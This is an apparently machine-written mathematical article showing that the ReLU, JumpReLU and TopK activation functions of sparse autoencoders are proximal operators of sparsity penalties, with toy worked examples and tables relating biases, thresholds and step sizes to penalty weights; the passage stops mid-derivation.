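# ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK as proximal operators of nonnegative sparsity penalties

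## Sparse autoencoders, nonnegative codes and proximal operators

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list that it learns from data. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, use SAEs mostly on language models. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model computes an activation, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The SAE takes this vector as its input.

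SAEs rewrite activations because the individual numbers are hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual hypothesis is that a model stores concepts as directions in the activation space, that it has more concepts than dimensions, and that only a few concepts are present at any token. If so, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions, and a method that recovers the directions recovers the concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), presents SAEs in these terms. *Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), lists some directions that SAEs have found in language models, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script.

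The hypothesis that each concept has one direction probably doesn't hold for every concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours and found smooth curved shapes, which a single direction cannot describe.

### The network and its factorization

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a weight matrix and adds a bias, which gives the pre-activation u. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to u, and the result is the code z. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix D and adds a bias of its own:

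u = Wᵀx + bₑ

z = σ(u)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here σ is the SAE's activation function, and x is an activation from the language model. Training adjusts W, D and the two biases so that x̂ is close to x and most of z is zero.

The matrix D is the dictionary and its columns d₁, d₂, … are the atoms. One coordinate of z, together with its encoder weights and its atom, is a latent. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" to distinguish the learned directions from the concepts that the language model supposedly contains. An SAE has many more latents than x has entries, but far fewer of them are nonzero on a typical input.

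ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. JumpReLU sets everything below a positive threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest entries, except any that are negative, and sets the rest to zero. All three therefore produce nonnegative codes.

A toy dictionary in two dimensions will do for most of the examples in this section:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

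Each atom has length 1. The activation (3.6, 0.8) equals 3d₁ + d₃, so (3, 0, 1) is a code for it. The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 2d₃, with code (0, 0, 2). If the two activations are the columns of a matrix X and their codes are the corresponding columns of a matrix Z, then X = DZ. For a real dataset, X ≈ DZ once the bias b has been subtracted from every column of X. Each column of Z is the code of one token, and each row holds the values of one latent across the whole dataset.

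Only Z has to be nonnegative. The atoms need entries of both signs because activations have them. Statisticians call this semi-nonnegative matrix factorization. According to *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (2015), Ding and colleagues introduced it by dropping the nonnegativity requirement from the data and one of the two factors, so that the method could handle data of mixed sign. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compared SAEs with semi-nonnegative factorization on DINOv2, a vision model, using a dictionary of 2,000 concepts. The SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but semi-nonnegative factorization gave more consistent results across runs. Classical factorization can set each entry of Z to any nonnegative value, whereas in an SAE each column of Z must be one the encoder can produce from the matching column of X.

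With nonnegative codes, the decoder can add atoms but not subtract them, so its reconstructions lie in a cone, as Bhalla and colleagues note. For the toy dictionary with b = 0, the cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are nonnegative. The activation (3, −0.5) lies outside it, and the closest reconstruction is (3, 0). Reconstructing (3, −0.5) exactly would require another atom that points downwards, such as (0, −1).

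### The objective

Many codes can reconstruct the same activation. The vector (1.2, 1.6) is 2d₃, but it is also 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, and reconstruction error cannot separate the two because it is zero for both. Something else has to express the preference for sparse codes. Dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs descend, does it by adding a penalty R to the squared error:

½‖x − Dz − b‖² + λR(z)

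For each activation, we find the code z that minimizes this sum, and over the dataset, we find the D and b that minimize the average of these minimum values. The positive number λ sets how much reconstruction error we accept for a sparser code. When the dictionary is fixed and only z is unknown, the problem is called sparse coding.

Two common sparsity penalties are the l1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, and the l0 penalty, which is the number of nonzero entries. (l0 is often called a norm, although it isn't one.) For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the code (0, 0, 2) has an l1 value of 2 and an l0 value of 1, while the code (1.2, 1.6, 0) has an l1 value of 2.8 and an l0 value of 2. Both penalties are therefore lower for the code that uses a single atom.

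Multiplying an atom by 10 and dividing its latent by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts that latent's contribution to the l1 penalty to a tenth. Without a limit on atom length, training could drive the penalty towards zero this way without switching off any latents. Barez and colleagues give this as the reason why SAEs typically hold the decoder's columns, which are the atoms, at length 1. Hindupur and colleagues require only that the length be at most 1. Under an l1 penalty the two constraints are equivalent, because lengthening a short atom and shrinking its latent to match always lowers the penalty. Rescaling doesn't change the l0 count, so an l0 penalty doesn't have this problem, but a fixed length is still useful because it sets the scale for thresholds such as JumpReLU's.

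Classical methods solve the sparse coding problem separately for each x, using an iterative algorithm. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not scale to modern language models. An SAE instead trains an encoder once, then computes each code in a single pass through it. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) treats sparse coding as an early example of this approach, called amortization.

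### Penalty, indicator, projection, proximal operator

Four definitions carry the rest of the argument, and single numbers are enough to illustrate them.

A penalty is a function that takes larger values on codes one wants to discourage. With λ = 0.5 and a single nonzero latent of value 3, the l1 penalty adds 1.5 to the objective and the l0 penalty adds 0.5. If the latent were 300, the l1 penalty would add 150 and the l0 penalty would still add 0.5.

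An indicator is a penalty that is zero on an allowed set and infinite everywhere else. For example, the indicator of the nonnegative numbers is 0 at 3 and infinite at −1. Adding it to the objective rules out negative codes whatever the value of λ, so the same formula can include both a hard constraint and an ordinary penalty.

Projection onto a set sends a point to the nearest point of that set. Projection onto the nonnegative numbers is ReLU, since it sends negative numbers such as −1 to 0 and leaves nonnegative numbers such as 3 unchanged.

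The proximal operator generalizes projection to any penalty:

prox(u) = the v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v)

*Proximal Algorithms* (Parikh and Boyd, 2013) describes the result as a compromise between making the function small and staying near u. If R is an indicator, the second term only excludes points, and the operator is a projection. With R(v) = ½v², λ = 0.5 and u = 3, the objective is 2.25 at v = 3, all from the penalty, and 4.5 at v = 0, all from the distance term. Its minimum is 1.5, at v = 2. This penalty shrinks every number by a third and never turns a nonzero number into zero, so it doesn't produce sparsity. To produce zeros from nonzero numbers, a penalty needs a kink at zero, like l1, or a jump there, like l0.

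Parikh and Boyd define the proximal operator only for convex functions, for which exactly one v attains the minimum. The l0 penalty is not convex, and at one borderline value of u, two values of v attain the minimum. When a penalty is a sum over coordinates, as l1 and l0 both are, the operator acts on each coordinate separately. A limit of k nonzero entries is not such a sum, so whether one latent stays nonzero depends on how large the others are.

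### One step of an old algorithm gives an encoder

Suppose the dictionary is fixed and the goal is to find the best code z for x. Let g(z) = ½‖x − Dz − b‖² be the squared-error part of the objective, with gradient Dᵀ(Dz + b − x). Ordinary gradient descent could minimize g alone, but the sparsity penalty makes the full objective harder to minimize. The l1 penalty has no derivative at zero, where most latents should end up. A version of gradient descent can handle such kinks, but it usually converges very slowly, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The l0 penalty is worse because it is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient doesn't indicate which way to move.

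The proximal gradient method keeps the two parts separate. Say the current code is a. Near a, replace g by a simple quadratic model, with a step size μ that controls how far the model can be trusted, and leave the penalty exactly as it is. The next code is the v that minimizes

g(a) + ∇g(a)ᵀ(v − a) + (1/2μ)‖v − a‖² + λR(v)

Multiply through by μ and complete the square. Up to a constant, which has no effect on where the minimum lies, the expression becomes

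½‖v − (a − μ∇g(a))‖² + μλR(v)

and this is the problem that defines a proximal operator, with μλ in the place of λ. So one proximal gradient step consists of an ordinary gradient step on the reconstruction error, followed by the proximal operator of the penalty. The method never needs a derivative of R.

Now start from the code with every latent at zero, a = 0, and take a step of size 1. The gradient at zero is Dᵀ(b − x), so the first iterate is

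z = prox(Dᵀx − Dᵀb)

One proximal gradient step from zero multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed function, so it has the form of an SAE encoder. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, replace D with a learned matrix W and −Dᵀb with a learned bias bₑ, which gives the encoder z = prox(Wᵀx + bₑ). They do this because one step from zero gives only a rough solution to the sparse coding problem, and learned weights can improve it. Running more steps would also help, but each would add a layer to the encoder.

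For any u the encoder weights produce, the activation function returns the exact minimizer of ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v). The encoder as a whole only approximates the best code for x. When W no longer has to equal D, describing the encoder as taking a gradient step on the reconstruction error is only an analogy.

### Where the idea comes from

The observation is older than the use of SAEs on language models. In 2011 Adam Coates and Andrew Ng reported that encoding image patches as max(0, wᵀx − λ) for each dictionary element w, which takes very little computation, could compete with much more elaborate methods in image classification. The explanations for this were only intuitive until Denil (2013) gave a mathematical one in Proposition 1 of *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*: these "soft threshold" features are exactly one proximal gradient step, of size 1 and starting from zero, on sparse coding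 with an l1 penalty and nonnegative codes. Denil also cautions that "non-negative sparse coding" elsewhere usually means that the dictionary is nonnegative as well, which is not the case here.

Denil also tested whether more steps would help. On two image datasets, with a fixed dictionary of 1,600 elements, classification accuracy was lower after many steps of two of the algorithms than after a single step. This is limited evidence for stopping early, because the settings had been tuned for the single step and the test measured how well a classifier could use the features, not how close the codes were to the optimum. Fawzi, Davies and Frossard (2014), in *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding*, repeated the derivation in an appendix and took it as a reason to use ReLU-like functions in neural networks, independent of the biological reasons given at the time.

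*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) derived a TopK autoencoder from a sparse coding algorithm that first picks which entries are nonzero and then solves for their values. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) trained autoencoders with an l1 penalty on the activations of models such as Pythia-70M, and the method spread. JumpReLU and TopK followed as improvements on ReLU, largely because an l1 penalty lowers the values of latents that should be active, an effect called shrinkage.

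In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues arrived at the same single step without citing Denil's report, and extended the interpretation from ReLU to JumpReLU and TopK. The table lists their three correspondences, which are proved in the next section, and applies each function to the earlier activation (3, −0.5). With the toy dictionary and zero bias, its pre-activation is u = (3, −0.5, 1.4).

| Activation function | Penalty it solves for | Output for u = (3, −0.5, 1.4) |
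|---|---|---|
| ReLU shifted down by λ | l1, negative codes forbidden | (2.5, 0, 0.9) with λ = 0.5 |
| JumpReLU with threshold √(2λ) | l0, negative codes forbidden | (3, 0, 1.4) with λ = 0.5 |
| TopK | indicator: at most k nonzero entries, none negative | (3, 0, 0) with k = 1 |

The 0.9 in the first row appears because the algorithm was stopped after one step. Atoms d₁ and d₃ overlap, so both respond to the same part of x. Two more steps bring the code to (2.5, 0, 0), the exact l1 solution.

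Zhu and colleagues conclude that choosing an activation function amounts to choosing a penalty, and they offer this as an explanation for why JumpReLU and TopK perform better. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) builds on their work. Hindupur and colleagues had earlier reached a stronger conclusion through a related approach, which treats ReLU and TopK as projections and builds JumpReLU from two pieces. They argue that different SAEs are not interchangeable, and that switching from one to another can reveal new concepts or hide old ones.

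Changing the activation function might change which factorization of the data counts as best, or it might only change how closely the network approaches the same one. The first possibility would matter a good deal to anyone who picks an activation function by comparing reconstruction error at equal sparsity. In the toy dictionary, the activation (3.6, 0.8) has the exact codes (3, 0, 1) and (3.6, 0.8, 0). Both have two nonzero entries, so their l0 penalties are equal, but the first has the lower l1 penalty because its entries sum to 4 rather than 4.4. But a trained SAE has free encoder weights, and its training loss may contain a different penalty from the one its activation function solves for, so a difference between the small problems need not persist in the trained network.

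## Deriving the penalty from each activation function

Zhu and colleagues state the three correspondences as a lemma and prove them in an appendix. In each short proof, they find the v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v) for an arbitrary pre-activation u and check that it equals the activation function's output. This shows that the given penalty yields the function, but doesn't rule out other penalties that yield the same one.

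The l1 and l0 penalties and the nonnegativity constraint act on each coordinate separately, so u and v are single numbers in the first two proofs.

### ReLU and the l1 penalty

For nonnegative v, the absolute value of v is just v, so the problem is to minimize the following over v ≥ 0:

½(v − u)² + λv

Completing the square turns this into

½(v − (u − λ))² + λu − ½λ²

The last two terms don't contain v, so we only need to minimize the remaining term, which is half the squared distance from v to u − λ. The best v is therefore the nonnegative number closest to u − λ, which is max(u − λ, 0), or ReLU applied to u − λ.

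This operator sets inputs below λ to zero and subtracts λ from inputs above it. The subtraction is called shrinkage, and an l1 penalty cannot zero the small inputs without also shrinking the large ones. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) gives the same identity under the name "soft nonnegative thresholding", which maps u to ReLU(u − λ).

When λ = 0, the function is plain ReLU and the penalty only forbids negative codes. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) follows Hindupur and colleagues in describing ReLU SAEs this way, as a projection onto the nonnegative codes with no sparsity penalty. This description is compatible with the one that uses λ > 0, but they differ in whether the downward shift is part of the penalty or part of u. The same choice arises with the encoder bias below.

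### JumpReLU and the l0 penalty

Now the penalty is λ if v is nonzero and nothing if v is zero:

½(v − u)² + λ·1(v ≠ 0), over v ≥ 0

The objective is ½u² at v = 0 and λ + ½(v − u)² at any positive v. If u is positive, the second expression is smallest at v = u, where it equals λ. The operator therefore outputs u if λ is smaller than ½u² and zero if λ is larger. The two values are equal at u = √(2λ).

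If u is negative, the minimizer is zero, because any positive v is further from u and adds a penalty of λ. The result is JumpReLU with threshold θ = √(2λ), so JumpReLU with threshold θ corresponds to an l0 penalty of weight λ = θ²/2. Here λ is the penalty for switching a latent on, and ½u² is the error from leaving it off.

At u = θ, both 0 and u are optimal. Zhu and colleagues keep u there, while the definition in *Gemma Scope* outputs zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, treats the value of the step function at its jump as a convention. The choice hardly matters in practice, because a pre-activation almost never exactly equals its threshold.

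Hindupur and colleagues build JumpReLU as the product of a ReLU and a step function, and they treat the step function as a projection onto a hypercube. This product describes JumpReLU correctly but doesn't give a single objective. The proximal derivation gives one, and its weight λ is in the same units as the λ of dictionary learning.

### TopK and the limit of k nonzero entries

For TopK, the penalty is the indicator function of the set of nonnegative codes with at most k nonzero entries. Changing λ does not affect this function, so k alone sets the sparsity.

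The coordinates no longer separate, but suppose we already knew the support S, meaning the set of at most k coordinates that may be nonzero. Then the rest would be easy. Each coordinate in S takes the nonnegative value closest to u_i, which is max(u_i, 0), and each coordinate outside S is zero. The total error comes to

½‖u‖² − ½ Σ max(u_i, 0)², summed over i in S

The first term is the same for every support, so the best support has the largest sum of squared positive parts, which means it contains the k largest positive entries of u. Suppose instead that S includes coordinate i but omits coordinate j, where u_j is positive and larger than u_i. Replacing i with j lowers the error by ½(u_j² − max(u_i, 0)²), which is positive, so S wasn't optimal. If u has fewer than k positive entries, the best code keeps all of them and its other entries are zero.

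The minimizer is therefore TopK followed by ReLU. Zhu and colleagues state which support is optimal without giving the swapping argument. Tam (2016), in *Regularity Properties of Non-Negative Sparsity Sets*, had already given a complete proof, which covers ties (each way of breaking the tie gives a minimizer) and inputs with fewer than k positive entries. Tam applies the ReLU first and then keeps the k largest entries, which gives the same code.

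The proof needs the ReLU because without it TopK can output negative numbers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues leave the ReLU out of their formula in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) but include it in their code. They found that the training curves were indistinguishable with and without it, because for reasonable k the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

### One vector through all three functions

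For the pre-activation u = (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, −0.8), a ReLU shift of 0.7 and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.7 zero the same entries, but the shift corresponds to an l1 penalty with weight λ = 0.7 and the threshold to an l0 penalty with weight λ = 0.7²/2 = 0.245.

| Activation function | Weight or limit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU shifted down by 0.7 | l1 weight 0.7 | (1.3, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.7 | l0 weight 0.245 | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
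| TopK | k = 1 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK | k = 2 | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| TopK | k = 3 | (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, 0) |

JumpReLU keeps a positive entry if dropping it would add more error than the 0.245 penalty for keeping it. Dropping 2.0 would add 2.0 to the error and dropping 1.2 would add 0.72, so both stay. Dropping 0.5 adds only 0.125, so it becomes zero. Dropping the last entry adds 0.32, which is more than 0.245, but it also becomes zero because the entry is negative and the code can't be.

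Under the l1 penalty, the shrunk code (1.3, 0.5, 0, 0) has a lower objective than the unshrunk code (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0), although both use the same two latents. The shrunk code has a squared-distance term of 0.935 and a penalty of 1.26, for a total of 2.195. The unshrunk code is closer to u, with a squared-distance term of only 0.445, but its penalty is 2.24, which brings its total to 2.685.

The third entry also shows why TopK doesn't rank by magnitude. With k = 3 it keeps 0.5 and drops −0.8, although −0.8 is larger in absolute value. Selecting a negative entry has no benefit, since the best nonnegative value there is zero, so the output would be the same with k = 4.

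JumpReLU and TopK with k = 2 give the same output on this vector, and would do so for any JumpReLU threshold between 0.5 and 1.2, which corresponds to an l0 weight between 0.125 and 0.72. Their outputs might differ on another vector. TopK behaves like a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with the input so that k latents stay active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same contrast by explaining that the number of active latents can vary under JumpReLU because no latent's threshold depends on the other latents.

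### An encoder bias adds an l1 term

The ReLU in the proof has an explicit shift λ, whereas the ReLU in an SAE is plain max(u, 0). Any shift in the SAE comes from the encoder's learned bias, which is already included in u, so we have to separate it from the rest of u to see what penalty it corresponds to.

Write u = c + β for one latent, where c is the correlation between the input and the latent's encoder weights, and β is the bias. Then

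½(v − c − β)² = ½(v − c)² − βv + terms without v

So measuring the distance from c instead of u adds −βv to the penalty. Parikh and Boyd list the general version of this as a rule for affine addition. Because v is nonnegative, it equals its l1 norm, so −βv is an l1 penalty of weight −β.

For a ReLU SAE, this is the whole penalty apart from the constraint. A bias of −0.7 gives an l1 weight of 0.7, exactly as in the table above. JumpReLU with threshold θ and bias β has a mixed penalty:

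(θ²/2)·l0 − β·l1

A JumpReLU latent with a negative bias therefore both thresholds and shrinks its output. With θ = 0.7, β = −0.3 and c = 2.0, the pre-activation of 1.7 passes the threshold, and the output is 1.7 rather than 2.0. Adding a bias to TopK keeps the limit of k nonzero entries and adds the same linear term to the penalty. TopK then ranks latents by c + β, so a latent with a large bias can be selected over one with a higher correlation. The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues has no such bias.

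A positive bias makes the l1 weight negative, which rewards activity. With θ = 0.7 and β = 0.3, a correlation of 0.5 would be below the threshold without the bias, but the bias raises the pre-activation to 0.8, so the latent switches on. The penalty at an output of 0.8 is 0.245 − 0.24 = 0.005. At an output of 2.0 it is −0.355, so having the latent on lowers the objective even before counting its effect on the reconstruction. If β is larger than θ, the latent is active even at zero correlation. The problem still has a minimizer, because the squared distance grows faster than the linear reward, but calling the sum a sparsity penalty would be misleading.

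*Jumping Ahead* uses a figure to show why two parameters help. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is high when its concept is present, and low but not always negative when the concept is absent. A ReLU can remove the false positives only by lowering the bias, which also reduces every correct value. JumpReLU can remove them by raising the threshold, without changing the bias. This corresponds to having two adjustable penalty weights per latent instead of ReLU's one.

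The bias also complicates Zhu and colleagues' explanation for why JumpReLU and TopK do better than ReLU. They argue that JumpReLU and TopK correspond to l0 penalties that don't vanish, whereas a ReLU SAE corresponds to an l1 penalty whose weight goes to zero. But they note in their appendix that a positive λ amounts to a bias, and that training can learn a separate bias for each latent. A ReLU SAE with negative biases has an l1 penalty of ordinary size. The weight is zero only if one counts the bias as part of the input, so the vanishing weight can't explain much. Shrinkage seems a better explanation, and it doesn't depend on how one counts the bias.

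### Part of the bias only centres the data

It would be convenient to read the l1 weight straight from the stored encoder bias. Unfortunately, that bias usually has another job as well.

The learned bias bₑ took the place of the term −Dᵀb in the single proximal gradient step. That term says nothing about sparsity. It only subtracts from x the constant vector b that the decoder will add back later. In bₑ, this centring term and the l1 term end up in the same number. We can separate them by writing

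Wᵀx + bₑ = Wᵀ(x − b) + β, with β = bₑ + Wᵀb

Reconstructing an input equal to b requires no latents, so its correlation with every latent should be zero. With this split it is zero, and only β belongs in the penalty.

The stored bias and β can have opposite signs. Suppose the atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) from the toy dictionary also serve as encoder weights, and the decoder bias is (1, 2). For d₁ the centring term is −1, so a stored bias of −0.5 means β = 0.5, which rewards activity even though the stored bias is negative. For d₃ the centring term is −2.2, so a stored bias of −2.5 means an l1 weight of 0.3, not 2.5.

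Only some architectures require this calculation. The ReLU baseline of Gao and colleagues subtracts a centring bias from the input before multiplying by the encoder weights, then adds a separate encoder bias, which is β. The JumpReLU encoder in *Jumping Ahead* doesn't subtract the decoder bias, so its stored bias contains both parts.

Even β may include a correction for overlapping dictionary directions as well as a penalty. Suppose that latent 1 of the toy dictionary is on at a value near 3 for almost every input. Since d₁ and d₃ have an inner product of 0.6, latent 1 then contributes about 1.8 to the correlation of latent 3. A bias of −1.8 on latent 3 would cancel that contribution and bring its output close to the correct value. Under the formula, this bias counts as an l1 weight of 1.8, although it corrects an error of the single step. Distinguishing such a correction from a penalty would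 require looking at which latents are active together, because the bias alone is not enough to tell.

### Each latent can have its own weight

The SAEs in *Gemma Scope* learn a different threshold θ_i for each latent i. The result still holds because we proved it for each coordinate separately, but each latent now has its own l0 weight, θ_i²/2, instead of a shared λ. The penalty is the sum of these weights over the active latents.

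Squaring makes the weights more unequal than the thresholds. An active latent with a threshold of 1.4 adds 0.98 to the penalty, four times as much as one with a threshold of 0.7, so two codes with the same number of active latents can have quite different penalties. Suppose the four latents in the worked example have thresholds of 0.7, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.7. JumpReLU then turns (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, −0.8) into (2.0, 0, 0.5, 0). It drops the 1.2 because 1.2²/2 = 0.72 is less than that latent's penalty of 0.98, and keeps the 0.5 because 0.5²/2 = 0.125 is more than that latent's penalty of 0.08. An unbiased TopK could never keep the 0.5 while dropping the 1.2.

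Biases likewise give each latent its own l1 weight, −β_i. But the loss used to train a JumpReLU SAE adds the same penalty for every active latent, so the penalties in the loss and the activation function generally differ.

### Step size

So far the proximal gradient step has had size 1. With a step of size μ, the gradient part gives μc instead of c, and the penalty weight becomes μλ. For an l0 penalty the latent is active when

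μc ≥ √(2μλ), or c ≥ √(2λ/μ)

A threshold θ on the raw correlation c therefore corresponds to λ = μθ²/2. With θ = 0.7 and μ = 0.5, the l0 weight λ is 0.1225, half its value at μ = 1. For an l1 penalty, the output is max(μc − μλ, 0), so the step size μ scales the output, but the latent still switches on at c = λ. For TopK, the step size also scales the values without changing which latents are kept.

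The step size matters because size 1 is often too large. The usual guarantee that a step doesn't raise the objective requires μ to be at most 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. For the toy dictionary L is 2, so the largest guaranteed step is 0.5. The limit is much smaller for SAEs. Zhu and colleagues use 16 latents per dimension of x. With atoms of length 1, the eigenvalues of DᵀD add up to the number of latents, and at most one eigenvalue per dimension of x is nonzero, so L is at least 16. The largest guaranteed step is therefore at most 1/16. With μ = 1/16, a threshold of 0.7 on the raw correlations corresponds to an l0 weight of about 0.015, compared with 0.245 at step size 1.

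In a trained SAE, μ depends on the learned weights. If a latent's encoder weights point along its atom, μ is their length divided by the atom's length. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so μ starts at 1, but training can change the lengths differently for each latent. A JumpReLU SAE applies its stored threshold τ to the pre-activation, which already includes the factor μ. If the latent has no bias, then τ = μθ and the l0 weight is τ²/(2μ). If the encoder weights don't point along the atom, no step size fits exactly and the l0 weight is only approximate.

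### The missing half

The factor ½ in front of the squared error is a convention that Zhu and colleagues use, but Gao and colleagues and *Jumping Ahead* don't. Without it, switching off a latent adds u² to the objective instead of ½u², so the JumpReLU threshold is √λ, and a threshold of 0.7 means λ = 0.49. For an l1 penalty, the shift is λ/2 instead of λ.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates shrinkage with a single latent that should have the value 1. With λ = 1, the latent comes out as 1/2 because the paper's loss doesn't multiply the squared error by 1/2. A reader who assumed that factor would calculate 0 and conclude that the latent had died.

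Fawzi and colleagues state the sparse coding problem without the factor of 1/2, but their gradient step comes from the version with it, so their formula shifts by λ where their stated problem calls for λ/2. This doesn't affect their argument, because λ is a free parameter there, but it would matter to someone who copied a value of λ from one paper to another. Other conventions have much larger effects. The code behind the Gated SAE paper divides the squared error by the dimension of x, which multiplies the effective sparsity weight by that dimension, and the baseline runs also divide by the average norm of x. This helps explain why many of the listed sparsity coefficients for Gemma-7B lie between 0.00001 and 0.0001.

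### Doubling the activations

A penalty weight also depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between language models and between layers of the same model. Suppose every activation doubles, the encoder has no leftover bias β, and nothing else changes. The vector from the worked example becomes (4.0, 2.4, 1.0, −1.6).

| Activation function | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
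| ReLU shifted down by 0.7 | (1.3, 0.5, 0, 0) | (3.3, 1.7, 0.3, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.7 | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (4.0, 2.4, 1.0, 0) |
| TopK with k = 2 | (2.0, 1.2, 0, 0) | (4.0, 2.4, 0, 0) |

When the data doubles, only TopK's output doubles exactly, while ReLU and JumpReLU also activate a third latent. Doubling both the data and the code multiplies the squared error by 4 and the l1 penalty by 2, but leaves the l0 penalty unchanged. To compensate, the l1 weight has to double, from 0.7 to 1.4, and the l0 weight has to quadruple, from 0.245 to 0.98. For JumpReLU, this means doubling the threshold. Parikh and Boyd's rule for rescaling the argument of a penalty gives the same factors. Any bias β has to double too, so the output of a TopK encoder with a fixed bias no longer scales in proportion to its input.

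This is why a penalty weight means little without its normalization. *Jumping Ahead* gives a training setting for the thresholds that assumes the dataset has a mean square of 1, while Gao and colleagues rescale every input to length 1. Scaling the whole dataset by a single factor makes penalty weights comparable between layers, but a token whose activation is twice as long as average still tends to get more active latents from ReLU or JumpReLU. Rescaling each input removes that difference, along with whatever information the length carried.

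### ProLU and Gated SAEs

Two other designs turn out to be JumpReLU with different parameters.

ProLU takes the correlation c and a bias b′, and outputs c if both c and c + b′ are positive, and zero otherwise. The bias affects whether the latent is on but is never added to the output, so the penalty has no l1 term. If b′ is negative, ProLU is JumpReLU with threshold −b′, and the l0 weight is b′²/2. If b′ is positive, it has no effect, and ProLU is plain ReLU.

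The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues divides the encoder into two parts, so that an l1 penalty in the training loss can act on one of them without shrinking the output of the other. A gate decides whether a latent is active, and a magnitude path computes its value. Each has its own weights and bias. For a single latent, the output is

ReLU(w_mag·(x − b) + b_mag) if w_gate·(x − b) + b_gate > 0, and 0 otherwise

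To save parameters, the two paths share a direction: w_mag = ρ·w_gate, where ρ is a learned positive number. Write p for w_gate·(x − b). The gate is open when p > −b_gate. Multiplying by ρ and adding b_mag to both sides turns this into

ρp + b_mag > b_mag − ρ·b_gate

The left side is the pre-activation of the magnitude path, so the gate acts as a threshold θ = b_mag − ρ·b_gate on that pre-activation, and the latent is a JumpReLU latent with bias b_mag. For example, ρ = 1.5, b_gate = −0.6 and b_mag = 0.1 give θ = 1.0. At p = 0.8 the gate is open and the output is 1.3, above the threshold. At p = 0.5 the gate is closed, and the magnitude path's pre-activation is 0.85, below the threshold. If the proximal operator takes ρp as its input, the penalty in this example is 0.5·l0 − 0.1·l1.

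If θ is negative, the gate is open whenever the magnitude path is positive, so the latent is an ordinary ReLU latent. All of this depends on the gate and magnitude paths sharing a direction in activation space. If their directions differ, no threshold on a single pre-activation can reproduce both. Tying the weights doesn't seem to hurt performance, since the tied version did slightly better in the paper's ablation.

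Activation functions with the same penalty can still perform differently. At a given sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than ProLU and about as well as Gated SAEs in Gao and colleagues' experiments, while JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK in *Jumping Ahead*. The studies used different language models, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, ProLU and JumpReLU compute practically the same family of functions, which suggests that training accounts for at least part of the difference between their results.

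### From parameters to penalty

The table lists the results for one latent, assuming a squared error with the factor ½, a step size of 1 and a correlation c = wᵀ(x − b). Here β is the bias left after centring. In every row, codes must also be nonnegative.

If the encoder weights are μ times the atom, the penalty weights are those in the table divided by μ. Removing the ½ from the squared error doubles each penalty weight. For example, a JumpReLU latent might have the atom (0.6, 0.8), encoder weights (0.3, 0.4), a stored bias of −1.3 and a threshold of 0.6, with a decoder bias of (1, 2). The encoder weights are half the atom, so μ = 0.5. Subtracting the centring term, −1.1, from the stored bias leaves β = −0.2. The table gives an l0 weight of 0.18 and an l1 weight of 0.2, and dividing by μ makes them 0.36 and 0.4. For a loss without the ½, they would be 0.72 and 0.8. Reading the l1 weight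 directly from the stored bias would have given 1.3.

| Activation function and parameters | l0 weight | l1 weight | Limit on nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with bias β | 0 | −β | none |
| JumpReLU with threshold θ, no bias | θ²/2 | 0 | none |
| JumpReLU with threshold θ and bias β | θ²/2 | −β | none |
| ProLU with bias b′ < 0 | b′²/2 | 0 | none |
| ProLU with bias b′ ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
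| Tied-weight Gated, θ = b_mag − ρ·b_gate > 0 | θ²/2 | −b_mag | none |
| Tied-weight Gated, θ ≤ 0 | 0 | −b_mag | none |
| TopK, no bias | 0 | 0 | k |
| TopK with bias β | 0 | −β | k |

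## Testing whether an activation has a penalty, and whether it has only one

The derivations above start from a penalty and arrive at an activation function. Someone who invents a new activation function starts with the function instead, and it may not solve any penalized least-squares problem. Even if it does, a different penalty might give exactly the same function, as happens with JumpReLU.

### The test

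From here on the weight λ is part of R, so the proximal operator sends u to the v that minimizes ½‖v − u‖² + R(v). If we expand the square and drop ½‖u‖², which doesn't depend on v, the same v maximizes

uᵀv − ½‖v‖² − R(v)

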